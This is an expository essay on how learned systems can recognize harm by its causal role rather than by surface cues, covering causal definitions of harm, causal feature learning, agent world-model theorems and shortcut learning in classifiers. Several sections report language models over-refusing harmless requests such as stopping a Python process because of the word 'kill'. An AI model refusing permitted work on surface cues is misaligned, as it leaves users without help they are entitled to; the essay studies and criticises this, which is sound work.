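# Recognizing harm by causal role rather than surface appearance in learned systems

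## Harm, hazard and surface cue

Many machine-learning systems are meant to recognize danger, but they sometimes react to what danger looks like instead of what causes it. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) report in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that language models often refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running Python program, because of that one word. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) showed 17 models images of emergencies and of harmless scenes that resemble them, and the models mistook ketchup for blood. Nobody is hurt in either case. Systems can also make the opposite mistake and miss something dangerous because it doesn't look dangerous, which can do far more harm.

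These mistakes occur in several kinds of system. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories. A vision-language model, the kind that made the ketchup mistake, takes images and text as input and produces text. Language models produce text, and developers train the ones behind chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, so that the main system does not have to check them itself.

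### Surface cues and functional properties

Changing one thing while holding everything else fixed distinguishes a cause of harm from something that merely accompanies it. A *surface cue* is an input feature that correlates with harm in the data, but changing it alone would not change whether harm results. A *functional property* is a property that, when changed alone, changes whether harm results or how much.

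If the Python question said "stop" instead of "kill", the user would need the same answer and use it the same way, so the word "kill" is a surface cue. Its object is a functional property, because changing the object changes the outcome. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for language models, makes this change by contrasting "kill a person" with "kill a Python process". Two inputs that differ in only one property form a *minimal pair*. The color of the ketchup stain is also a surface cue, since dyeing it green would leave nobody better or worse off. An open wound under the same red stain would be a functional difference, because somebody would then need a doctor.

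In symbols, let $H$ be the amount of harm, $S$ a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), and $R$ all the other features of the scene or request. Write $do(S=1)$ for an *intervention*, which means setting $S$ from outside while leaving its other causes untouched. For a surface cue,

$$P(H \mid S=1) \neq P(H \mid S=0), \quad \text{but} \quad P(H \mid do(S=1, R=r)) = P(H \mid do(S=0, R=r))$$

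for every setting $r$ of the other features. The first half is a fact about the data, and a system that learns from data will pick it up. The second half is a fact about the world. For a functional property the two sides of the equation differ for at least one $r$. One has to be a little careful about what goes into $R$. It should hold the other features of the input but not the steps by which harm then comes about, since a blade's sharpness would seem to make no difference if one also held the depth of the cut fixed.

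A visible feature can cause harm, as the edge of a blade does, so "surface" does not mean "visible". The same kind of feature can also be a surface cue in one case and a cause in another. The color of ketchup makes no difference to what it does to anyone, but the color of a traffic light changes what drivers do and therefore who gets hit.

### Hazards need an action and someone exposed

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. This definition is so broad that, as the guide acknowledges, all products contain hazards. The guide uses two further terms to separate the dangerous from the harmless. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed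 to a hazard. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on how exposed someone is, whether a harmful event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

A kitchen knife poses a much greater risk at the edge of a table, within a toddler's reach, than in a closed drawer. A narrower usage of *hazard* reflects some of this difference by defining a hazard as a source of potential harm under normal interaction. Under this definition, the knife is a hazard on the table but not in the drawer. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) takes the definition from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA and distinguishes a hazard from an *anomaly*, which is something out of place or unexpected that may or may not be dangerous.

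Harm depends on the action as much as the exposure. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for robots built around cases like the following. A plant stands on a windowsill with a power strip directly below. The robot can move the power strip safely, but if it waters the plant, water may run onto the strip and cause an electrical accident. Without the strip, watering the plant would be harmless, so the danger comes from the combination.

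A detector that classifies only the image must give the windowsill the same label whether the proposed action is moving the power strip or watering the plant, and that label will be wrong for one of them. Recognizing power strips more accurately would not help. The guard model therefore classifies the image and the proposed action together.

### Two causal definitions of harm

The standards guide lists the kinds of damage that count as harm, but it does not specify when an action has harmed someone or what the outcome should be compared with. The most common answer in philosophy is that an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. This definition implies that a friend who considers giving you golf clubs and then keeps them has harmed you, because you would have been better off with the clubs, yet few people would call this harm.

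Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, repair the comparison by adding a baseline and a stricter notion of cause. They start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of its causes. One variable, $O$, is the outcome. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), usually from the point of view of the person affected. A default utility $d$ is the baseline. An action $X=x$ that leads to outcome $o$ harms the person if there is an alternative action $x'$ such that:

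- **H1:** $u(o) < d$, so the outcome falls below the default.
- **H2:** for some outcome $o'$ with $u(o) < u(o')$, doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

So an action harms someone when it causes an outcome that is both worse than an alternative and below the default.

For an action to have "caused" an outcome in the technical sense used here, both must actually have happened, and switching to $x'$ must yield $o'$, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Holding variables fixed is needed for awkward cases. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack an instant before a cannonball hits him, and the cannonball would have killed him anyway. The heart attack did him no harm under a simple comparison, since he would have died without it, but that is absurd. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives without the heart attack, so the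 heart attack did harm him.

Beckers and colleagues also define a stronger notion, strict harm, for which the alternative must not have turned out worse than what happened. Their example is a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by swerving into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle. If Bob's utility is 1 when uninjured, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the vehicle, and the default is 1, then the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him compared with doing nothing, because the collision would have been worse. Bob might reply that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, the harm is strict. Applying the definition shows that the disagreement is about which options were open, but does not settle it.

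Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the baseline in a different place. Instead of a default utility they choose a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment or following the standard guidelines. Leaving out background conditions, the harm of action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,y^*) - U(a,y)\}.$$

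$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that would have followed from the default action. The formula weights each possible value $y^*$ of this outcome by its probability given what actually happened, and counts only the cases where the person would have been better off.

In an example from Beckers and colleagues, whether a diner harms a waiter depends on the default. The diner thinks about tipping and decides against it. Suppose the waiter's utility is 1 with a tip and 0 without. H2 holds, since the decision caused the worse of two outcomes. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is 1. Since $0 < 1$, H1 also holds, and the diner harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0, so H1 fails and the diner merely failed to do the waiter a favor. The formula gives the same two answers. If tipping is the default action, the waiter would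 have had 1 and has 0, so the harm is 1. If not tipping is the default, the actual and default actions coincide and the harm is 0. A camera over the table would record the same scene in both countries, so the difference between the verdicts must come from something the camera doesn't record.

The two groups disagree about harder cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then suffers a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the recommended treatment is the default action, the formula returns zero harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient has "no treatment" in mind as the default, which makes the harm positive. They also offer a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition. An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and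 an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it lets one hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired.

Both objections have some force. For recognizing harm, the disagreement matters less than what the two sides share, which is that somebody has to choose a baseline and reasonable people may choose different ones. The choice of baseline affects even the Python question. A needless refusal is a small harm compared with a default in which the user gets an answer, but a failure to benefit compared with having no assistant at all. The second description seems closer to what Röttger and colleagues mean when they write that exaggerated caution "does not obviously cause harm itself".

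Counting how people fare is not enough to measure harm. Richens and colleagues show this with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Survival is 80 percent under both. But everyone who dies under treatment 1 would also have died untreated, whereas half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered on their own. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

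They also prove a more general result about training objectives that can be computed from actions and outcomes alone, without a causal model. For any such objective, under mild conditions on the user's preferences, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that would make the objective favor a needlessly harmful action, meaning one for which an alternative does at least as well on average with less expected harm. Retraining on data from after the change does not fix this. The proof does not establish how often such changes occur in practice.

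### Surface risk and outcome risk

*Surface risk* is how dangerous an input seems. *Outcome risk* is how much harm would follow if someone fulfilled the request or took the action. One way to quantify it is the expected value of $h$. Wu and colleagues, who call surface risk "semantic risk", classify each kind of risk as low or high, which gives a table with four cells. They also used this scheme to build a set of test requests called CB-Bench.

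| | Low outcome risk | High outcome risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low surface risk** | *Plain safety*: watering a plant with nothing electrical nearby | *Hidden danger*: watering a plant above a power strip |
| **High surface risk** | *Apparent danger*: killing a Python process; ketchup on a shirt | *Open danger*: killing a person; blood from a wound |

The two risks agree in plain safety and open danger. They disagree in hidden danger and apparent danger, which are the *mismatched cases*. A system that raises the alarm exactly when surface risk is high gets both matched cases right, but it misses every hidden danger (a *missed harm*) and flags every apparent danger (a *false alarm*). When a language model declines a harmless request, the false alarm is usually called *over-refusal*. Changing such a system's sensitivity does not help much, because the same change that removes false alarms adds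 missed harms.

The table is a simplification. Both risks come in degrees, and it is not always obvious which parts of a request are surface. Wu and colleagues separate the two risks by writing each test request as a background sentence, which sets the surface risk, and a question, which sets the outcome risk. In other requests, the background can reveal that the person asking means to hurt someone. It then affects the outcome risk too, because the same answer will do more damage if given to that person.

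The larger difficulty is that ordinary data contain mostly matched cases, on which a rule that follows surface risk and a rule that follows outcome risk give identical answers. If 2 percent of the inputs in a test are mismatched, the surface rule still scores 98 percent, and all its errors are on the apparent and hidden dangers.

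## How causal feature learning separates causes from correlates

To tell whether a feature is a surface cue or a functional property, one has to change that feature and leave the rest of the input alone. This assumes the input is already divided into features, such as the word "kill" or the color of a stain. A camera supplies only a grid of pixel values, and no single pixel is a hazard. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) presents a method, called *causal feature learning*, for building the relevant features from pixels with few experiments.

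### Grouping images by prediction and by effect

The pixels, or *micro-variables*, make up an image $I$. The *target* $T$ is an event that happens (1) or doesn't (0), and the aim is to find what in the image causes it. This is hard because hidden variables may influence both the image and the target. Chalupka and colleagues write $H$ for these hidden variables, so $H$ no longer stands for the amount of harm.

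Two images $i$ and $j$ belong to the same *observational class* if the target is equally probable given either of them:

$$P(T \mid I=i) = P(T \mid I=j).$$

These classes form the observational partition. An ordinary classifier with enough data learns something close to this partition, which is all that prediction requires. But a feature can predict an outcome well without influencing it. For example, a barometer predicts the weather very well, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

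To capture influence, let $\mathrm{man}(I=i)$ mean replacing the image with $i$ while leaving everything else, including $H$, as it was. Two images belong to the same *causal class* if

$$P(T \mid \mathrm{man}(I=i)) = P(T \mid \mathrm{man}(I=j)).$$

The observational and the causal probability differ only in how they weight the hidden variables:

$$P(T\mid I=i)=\sum_h P(T\mid i,h)\,P(h\mid i), \qquad P(T\mid \mathrm{man}(I=i))=\sum_h P(T\mid i,h)\,P(h).$$

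When we observe an image $i$, it gives us evidence about $h$, whatever produced it, so we use $P(h \mid i)$. If we put the image there ourselves, it tells us nothing about $h$, and we use $P(h)$ instead.

The causal feature $C$ is the label of an image's causal class. A causal class may contain several observational classes, and the *spurious correlate* $S$ is a number that distinguishes them. Chalupka and colleagues prove that $C$ and $S$ together retain everything in the image that helps predict $T$, and that no variable with the same predictive power has lower entropy, which roughly means that none is more compact. Only $C$ carries information about what happens to $T$ when somebody changes the image.

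Both $C$ and $S$ are *macro-variables*, which pixels constitute rather than cause, just as atoms constitute a table. Changing $C$ alone therefore means finding another image with a different $C$ and the same $S$, and such an image does not always exist.

### One experiment per group

The definition of $S$ works only if every observational class fits inside a single causal class. According to the *Causal Coarsening Theorem*, this is almost always true, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero among the possible probability distributions, just as a line has no area in a square. One can then get the causal partition by merging observational classes, without splitting any.

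The theorem saves a great deal of work. Without it, one would have to run an experiment on every image, and there are about $10^{30}$ black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels. With it, the procedure is as follows:

1. Group the images by how strongly they predict the target, using ordinary data.
2. Pick one image from each group and find out by experiment how probable the target is when somebody puts that image in place.
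3. Give the result to every other image in the group as its label.
4. Train a network on these labels.

The number of experiments equals the number of groups, so grouping helps only if the groups are large. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) points out that if every image has its own effect, each causal class contains one image and there is nothing to merge.

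### An exposed conductor and some litter

Take photographs of industrial yards. In half of the yards a live electrical conductor lies exposed ($C=1$). Independently of this, half of the yards are poorly maintained ($H=1$), which leads to accidents of other kinds and which the camera cannot see. It can see litter ($S=1$), and litter lies around in exactly the poorly maintained yards. The probability of an injury is

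$$P(\text{injury}) = 0.1 + 0.5\,C + 0.3\,H.$$

Someone who only observes yards can infer $H$ from the litter, but setting the conductor and the litter directly doesn't change maintenance, so $H$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and contributes $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ on average.

| What the yard contains | P(injury) if one finds it so | P(injury) if one makes it so |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 |
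| Litter only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Conductor only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Conductor and litter | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The photographs fall into four classes by observation but only two by intervention. Four experiments are enough to discover this, however many photographs there are. They would show that adding litter does not change the probability of injury, so litter is a surface cue, and that exposing the conductor raises that probability by 0.5, so exposure is a functional property.

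Chalupka and colleagues tested their method on artificial images with the same structure. A horizontal bar made the target more likely, and a vertical bar appeared exactly when a hidden cause of the target was present. They trained a small network on labels obtained through the theorem, then had an algorithm make the smallest edits to images that, according to the network, would change the target. About 40 percent of the edits failed. After twenty rounds of adding the edited images to the training data with their true effects, only 6 percent failed, and the edits left the vertical bars alone. Evidently, correct causal labels on ordinary images were not enough here, and the network also needed training on the edits it had gotten wrong.

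### When the theorem fails

Suppose now that the conductor and poor maintenance are equally dangerous, so that both weights are 0.4. The observed probabilities become 0.1 with neither litter nor the conductor, 0.5 with litter only, 0.5 with the conductor only, and 0.9 with both. Litter alone and a live conductor alone now fall into the same observational class, although the probabilities under intervention are 0.3 without the conductor and 0.7 with it. The causal partition splits that class, so it is not a coarsening of the observational one.

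The procedure can then mislabel dangerous yards. If the experimenter happens to pick a littered yard to represent the middle class, the experiment gives 0.3, and the procedure assigns that label to every yard with a bare live conductor and no litter.

The tie occurs only when the weights are exactly equal. If we plot every possible pair of weights as a point in a square, the ties lie on its diagonal, which has no area. The 2014 paper, however, states the theorem for distributions that share a given observational partition. If that partition already groups litter with conductors, the weights in this family of examples must be equal, and the theorem fails every time. The later version, which Huang and colleagues restate, avoids this problem by fixing the causal classes and the way hidden causes produce the images. The tie is then a coincidence among the remaining possibilities.

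Kinney and Watson (2020) note in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that results for "almost all" distributions matter only if one accepts this measure as a guide to which distributions one will meet. It may be a poor guide, because a site manager who adds safeguards until every kind of yard meets the same risk limit produces ties on purpose. Near-ties are also a problem with finite data. With weights of 0.41 and 0.39, the theorem holds, but the two middle probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and the difference reaches two standard errors only after roughly 5,000 observations of each kind of yard.

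$C$ can also include a correlation that isn't causal. Suppose 80 percent of yards with an exposed conductor are poorly maintained, compared with 20 percent of those without, and no litter is visible. With the original weights, the probability of injury is then 0.84 when a conductor is observed and 0.16 when none is, while the probabilities under intervention are still 0.75 and 0.25. Both partitions have the same two classes, so $S$ has nothing left to record, yet part of the association between conductors and injury is due to maintenance. An appendix to *Visual Causal Feature Learning* describes this possibility in general terms. A system can identify the classes correctly and still overestimate how much covering the conductor would reduce the risk of injury.

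### Changing the scene and changing the picture

The right-hand column of the yard table is correct only because it describes changes to the yard itself. In the original theory, $T$ is an action by someone viewing the image. A barometer reading, for example, can make somebody pack an umbrella without affecting the weather. The operation $\mathrm{man}(I=i)$ therefore changes the pixels without changing the scene they show.

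Changing the image is the wrong intervention for physical harm, because editing the conductor out of a photograph leaves the yard as dangerous as before. Under this intervention, the probability of injury is 0.5, the average over all yards, whatever the image shows. All images therefore fall into one causal class, and the theory, applied literally, finds no visual cause of injury.

The remedy is to take the physical state of the yard as the micro-variables. The mathematics allows this, because *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extends the theory to any finely measured cause and effect and constructs macro-variables for both. But experiments on yards are much more expensive than experiments on pictures, and nobody should expose people to live wires to count injuries, so in practice the experiment would need a simulator or a test instrument. A photograph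 also may not determine the physical state. A live conductor and a dead one can look identical, in which case no grouping of photographs will separate them.

### What it costs to ignore a cue

A system that has found $C$ can still have reason to keep $S$. In the yard example, litter is informative because it reveals poor maintenance. The table compares a predictor that uses only the conductor with one that uses both features. The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of injury and the outcome (1 for an injury, 0 for none), so lower is better. Both predictors learned from yards where litter goes with poor maintenance.

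| When tested on yards where | Conductor only | Conductor and litter |
|---|---|---|
| litter goes with poor maintenance | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| litter has nothing to do with maintenance | 0.1875 | 0.21 |
| litter goes with good maintenance | 0.1875 | 0.255 |

Using litter as a cue improves the predicted probabilities of injury while the correlation lasts and makes them worse when it disappears or reverses. If the system only has to answer whether an injury is more likely than not, litter never changes the answer, and the predictors with and without it are both right 75 percent of the time. However, litter alone would trigger an alarm set to go off at a probability of 0.3. That alarm is justified as a prediction, since such yards have an injury probability of 0.4, but picking up the litter would not make an injury less likely.

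Real data often look like the first row. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) took 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research to decide which features cause the target. They trained models on one population and tested them on another. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were more accurate on both populations than models with only causal features. Methods designed to find stable causal relations, such as invariant risk minimization, did no better than ordinary models given the causal features. Even adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy on new populations. For diabetes, these effects include high blood pressure and heart disease.

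Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets hardly test the theory. In three of them, many non-causal features kept almost the same relation to the target in the new population, while several features classified as causal did not, which suggests wrong classifications or unmeasured common causes. They also ran a simple simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all features performed better when the non-causal relation stayed as it was in training, and the model with only the causal feature performed better when the sign of that relation flipped.

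These findings are compatible, and Nastl and Hardt say that theirs do not contradict the theory. Whether to ignore a cue depends on how likely the correlation is to break and how serious the resulting mistakes would be. Diabetes will still raise blood pressure in another city, so that correlation should hold there. A cue for harmful requests is much less safe to rely on, because someone trying to get past a filter can break the correlation deliberately.

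### Grouping by what matters to someone

Causal feature learning groups causes by the probabilities of their effects, without asking whether the effects are good or bad. Kinney and Watson object that this merges things that ought to stay apart and separates things that ought to go together. In their example a person decides what to smoke, and the effect is the age at which the person dies. The (invented) probabilities under intervention are:

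| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The rows for the two kinds of cigarette differ slightly, so the original method treats them as different causes, although "smoker" and "non-smoker" would be enough for most purposes. The columns for dying before 50 and dying at 90 or later are identical, so the method merges them into a single absurd effect, "under 50 or at least 90".

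Their alternative, *pragmatic causal feature learning*, adds a utility for every combination of cause and effect. The last column below shows the sum of these utilities, each weighted by its probability above.

| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1100 | 2100 | 2150 | 1772.00 |
| Other brand | −990 | 1050 | 2050 | 2145 | 1729.32 |
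| Nothing | −1000 | 1000 | 2000 | 2050 | 1947.05 |

Two effects now count as the same only if they have equal utility whatever the cause, so an early death and a very late one count as different. Two causes count as the same if both achieve the highest expected utility or if neither does. Not smoking has the highest expected utility, 1947.05, and both kinds of cigarette have less, so the two kinds count as the same cause, as one would want. Kinney and Watson also prove a counterpart of the coarsening theorem for causes, so one can still group by observation first and experiment afterwards.

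The objection applies to recognizing harm. If a frayed carpet and an exposed conductor each injured somebody with probability 0.75, a method that uses only the probability of injury would put them in the same class, even though the carpet causes bruises and the conductor kills. The method also needs some measure of severity.

The proposed rule for causes is too coarse for hazard detection. It puts the best actions in one class and all others in another, so an option slightly worse than not smoking would share a class with swallowing poison. Grouping by equal expected utility, which Kinney and Watson use for the observational step, preserves differences in degree but separates the two kinds of cigarette again, because their expected utilities are 1772 and 1729. A hazard detector would presumably need an intermediate rule that groups actions of roughly equal expected harm.

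Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method trivializes the problem, because a method that takes someone's interests as input may only return those interests as output. They answer that discovery always serves some goal. This is disputable as a claim about all of science but hard to avoid for harm, since the definitions of harm already require someone to choose a baseline and say how good each outcome is. The causal part of the method is still needed once the utilities are given, because one still has to find out what each action leads to.

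### Do robust agents have to learn causes?

Nobody runs this procedure on most deployed systems. They learn from large amounts of data, and may learn causes from it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that makes good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment has learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

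An agent here is anything that chooses decisions to achieve high utility. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by some amount, and random mixtures of these. If the regret is zero under all such changes, one can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the complete causal graph of everything that influences the utility, with all its probabilities. If the regret is at most $\delta$, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

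The yards, with their original weights, show how the reconstruction works. Suppose an agent decides whether to flag a yard. It gains 0.5 for flagging one where an injury follows, loses 0.5 for flagging one where none does, and gets nothing for staying silent, so it should flag whenever the probability of injury exceeds 0.5. The agent cannot see the yard, but it knows the intervention, in which the experimenter exposes the conductor with probability $q$ and otherwise prevents any injury. The probability of injury is $0.75q$, so a perfect agent starts flagging at $q = 2/3$. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the agent switch at 2/3 can calculate the causal effect of exposing the conductor as $0.5 \div (2/3) = 0.75$.

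The experimenter can also add or remove litter. A perfect agent still switches at 2/3, which shows that litter has no effect. An agent that had memorized the observed probabilities would use 0.9 with litter and 0.6 without, so it would switch at about 0.56 and 0.83 respectively. Between each of these points and 2/3, it makes the wrong decision, with regret of up to 0.125. An agent with low regret across all these mixtures therefore cannot be relying on the litter.

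The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under interventions on every relevant variable of the environment, including those it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the task easier, so that whatever knowledge it requires is also necessary when the agent has to work out the change for itself.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise a fixed habit would be enough.
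- The decision does not itself affect the parts of the environment that matter to the utility. Flagging a yard must not make it safer, which is an odd restriction for a safety system.
- The environment is not one of a measure-zero set of exceptions, for instance one where a variable alters the spread of the outcome but never its average.

Later work removes the restriction on decisions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as robots.

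None of this shows that any particular network has learned the causes of harm. The theorem applies only to agents with low regret under interventions, and a high score on ordinary test data does not establish that, because the litter rule scores well there too. Crossed test sets, which vary cause and cue separately, check only a few of these interventions. The theorem also does not guarantee that training can produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data do not determine the causal structure, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all the changes.

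The proof also establishes less than the word "model" suggests. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* argues that the result is only about behavior. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model by querying the agent, but the agent may not contain a distinct component that represents the world and that it consults when deciding. The post compares this to working out a utility function from somebody's bets, which does not show that the person calculates with one. This seems right, and it means the theorem gives no guidance on where in a network to look for a causal model. The post also criticizes the assumption that the agent learns of each intervention directly, since real agents have to find out through their senses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops a similar assumption and studies what an agent must remember if it observes only its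 own history.

In a follow-up, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. From the choices of such an agent one can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

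$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses switching points. The agent chooses between two goals, such as getting a result at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or getting it more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches its preference reveals how likely it considers the result.

The bound is weakest for rare accidents, where a strong bound would be most useful for safety. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for an event of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.11. For an accident of probability 0.01 it is at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would still satisfy the bound. Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn any of these probabilities, so the guarantee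 does not cover a system that never plans more than one step ahead.

Competence at many goals also requires less causal knowledge than competence in many environments. An agent that knows the probabilities of the next state can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. It needs to know that only when somebody intervenes on one of them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomize and that see only part of their environment, provided $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that randomizes must still learn about its environment, but the estimate one can extract from it is less precise.

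*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that an agent has low regret on average over a set of goals. Its theorems recover what would happen if the agent took a given action, but without further assumptions they do not recover counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened to the same person had the agent acted otherwise. The formula for harm in *Counterfactual harm* requires these counterfactuals, so an agent could know the survival rates of both treatments in that paper's example perfectly and still not know which is more harmful.

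## Why image classifiers rely on texture and other shortcuts

An ordinary image classifier only has to do well on images like those it trained on, rather than keep regret low under interventions. Many different rules do well on such images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can classify every one of these pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. This network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

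The position rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on surface cues. It works on the training distribution but fails when those cues no longer accompany the target. Shortcuts differ from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. The usual test set is a random sample from that source, so it exposes overfitting but not shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognized cows well on grass but not on a beach. Another classifier, which detected pneumonia in X-rays, had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

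Training data often contains shortcuts. Cows often stand on grass, so collecting more photographs of cows usually preserves the correlation between the two. It is less obvious why a classifier learns to rely on the grass when the cow is also in the picture.

### An easy cue uses up the training signal

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. For a choice between two labels, the usual loss on one example is the cross-entropy

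$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the network favors the correct label, and it grows with the network's confidence in that label. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 when the network favors neither label ($m=0$) and 0.007 at $m=5$, so an example the network already classifies correctly with high confidence has almost no further influence.

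Suppose a hazard detector trains on 100 photographs, and the presence or absence of a warning sign matches the label in 95 of them. If the network uses only the sign, its loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln(95/5) \approx 2.9$ on those 95 photographs, which removes 71 percent of the initial loss. An exposed conductor is harder to recognize, but its presence or absence matches the label in all 100. Before the network learns about the sign, the total gradient toward using the conductor is $100 \times 0.5 = 50$. Afterwards it is $95 \times 0.05 + 5 \times 0.95 = 9.5$, and half of that comes from the five photographs where the sign misleads. A large network can eliminate the remaining gradient by memorizing those five photographs, without learning to recognize a conductor. If the sign matched all 100 labels, the gradient would shrink toward zero as the network learned to use the sign.

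*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, after the gradient that determines how training changes the weights. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more precise definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and overlap in the examples that contain them. The proof covers a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights.

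In the paper's main experiment with digits, a network had to tell handwritten 0–4 from 5–9. Each digit was red or green, and the color agreed with the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a rule that used only the digit's shape could score at most 75 percent. With ordinary training, the network scored 91.1 percent on the training images and 23.7 percent on the test images. A network trained on gray digits scored 73.0 percent in the test, so the shapes were learnable.

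A penalty on large outputs raised the test score on colored digits to 68.4 percent, although the experimenters tuned it with access to the test images. The penalized network still learned the color cue, but with less confidence, and it also learned the shapes. The paper compares ordinary training to studying a chess book in which a red arrow marks every best move. Learning the arrows is fine, but a reader who can score perfectly with them has no reason to learn chess.

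Networks can ignore a feature that predicts the class almost as well as the one they use, so their reliance on a shortcut such as color isn't always explained by its being the better predictor during training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on images with a handwritten digit at the top and a small photograph below. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. The digit determined the class, and a network trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4 percent right. But after training on the joined images, all four types of network ignored the photographs. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on the outputs, whereas replacing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance.

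Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. They also tested small networks on artificial data in which the simple feature was right 95 percent of the time and each of the complex features 100 percent. The networks still used only the simple feature and were wrong about 5 percent of the time, although they reached 100 percent accuracy when the simple feature was absent. The networks remain confident even when several complex features contradict the simple one, so their confidence can't be used to detect the problem.

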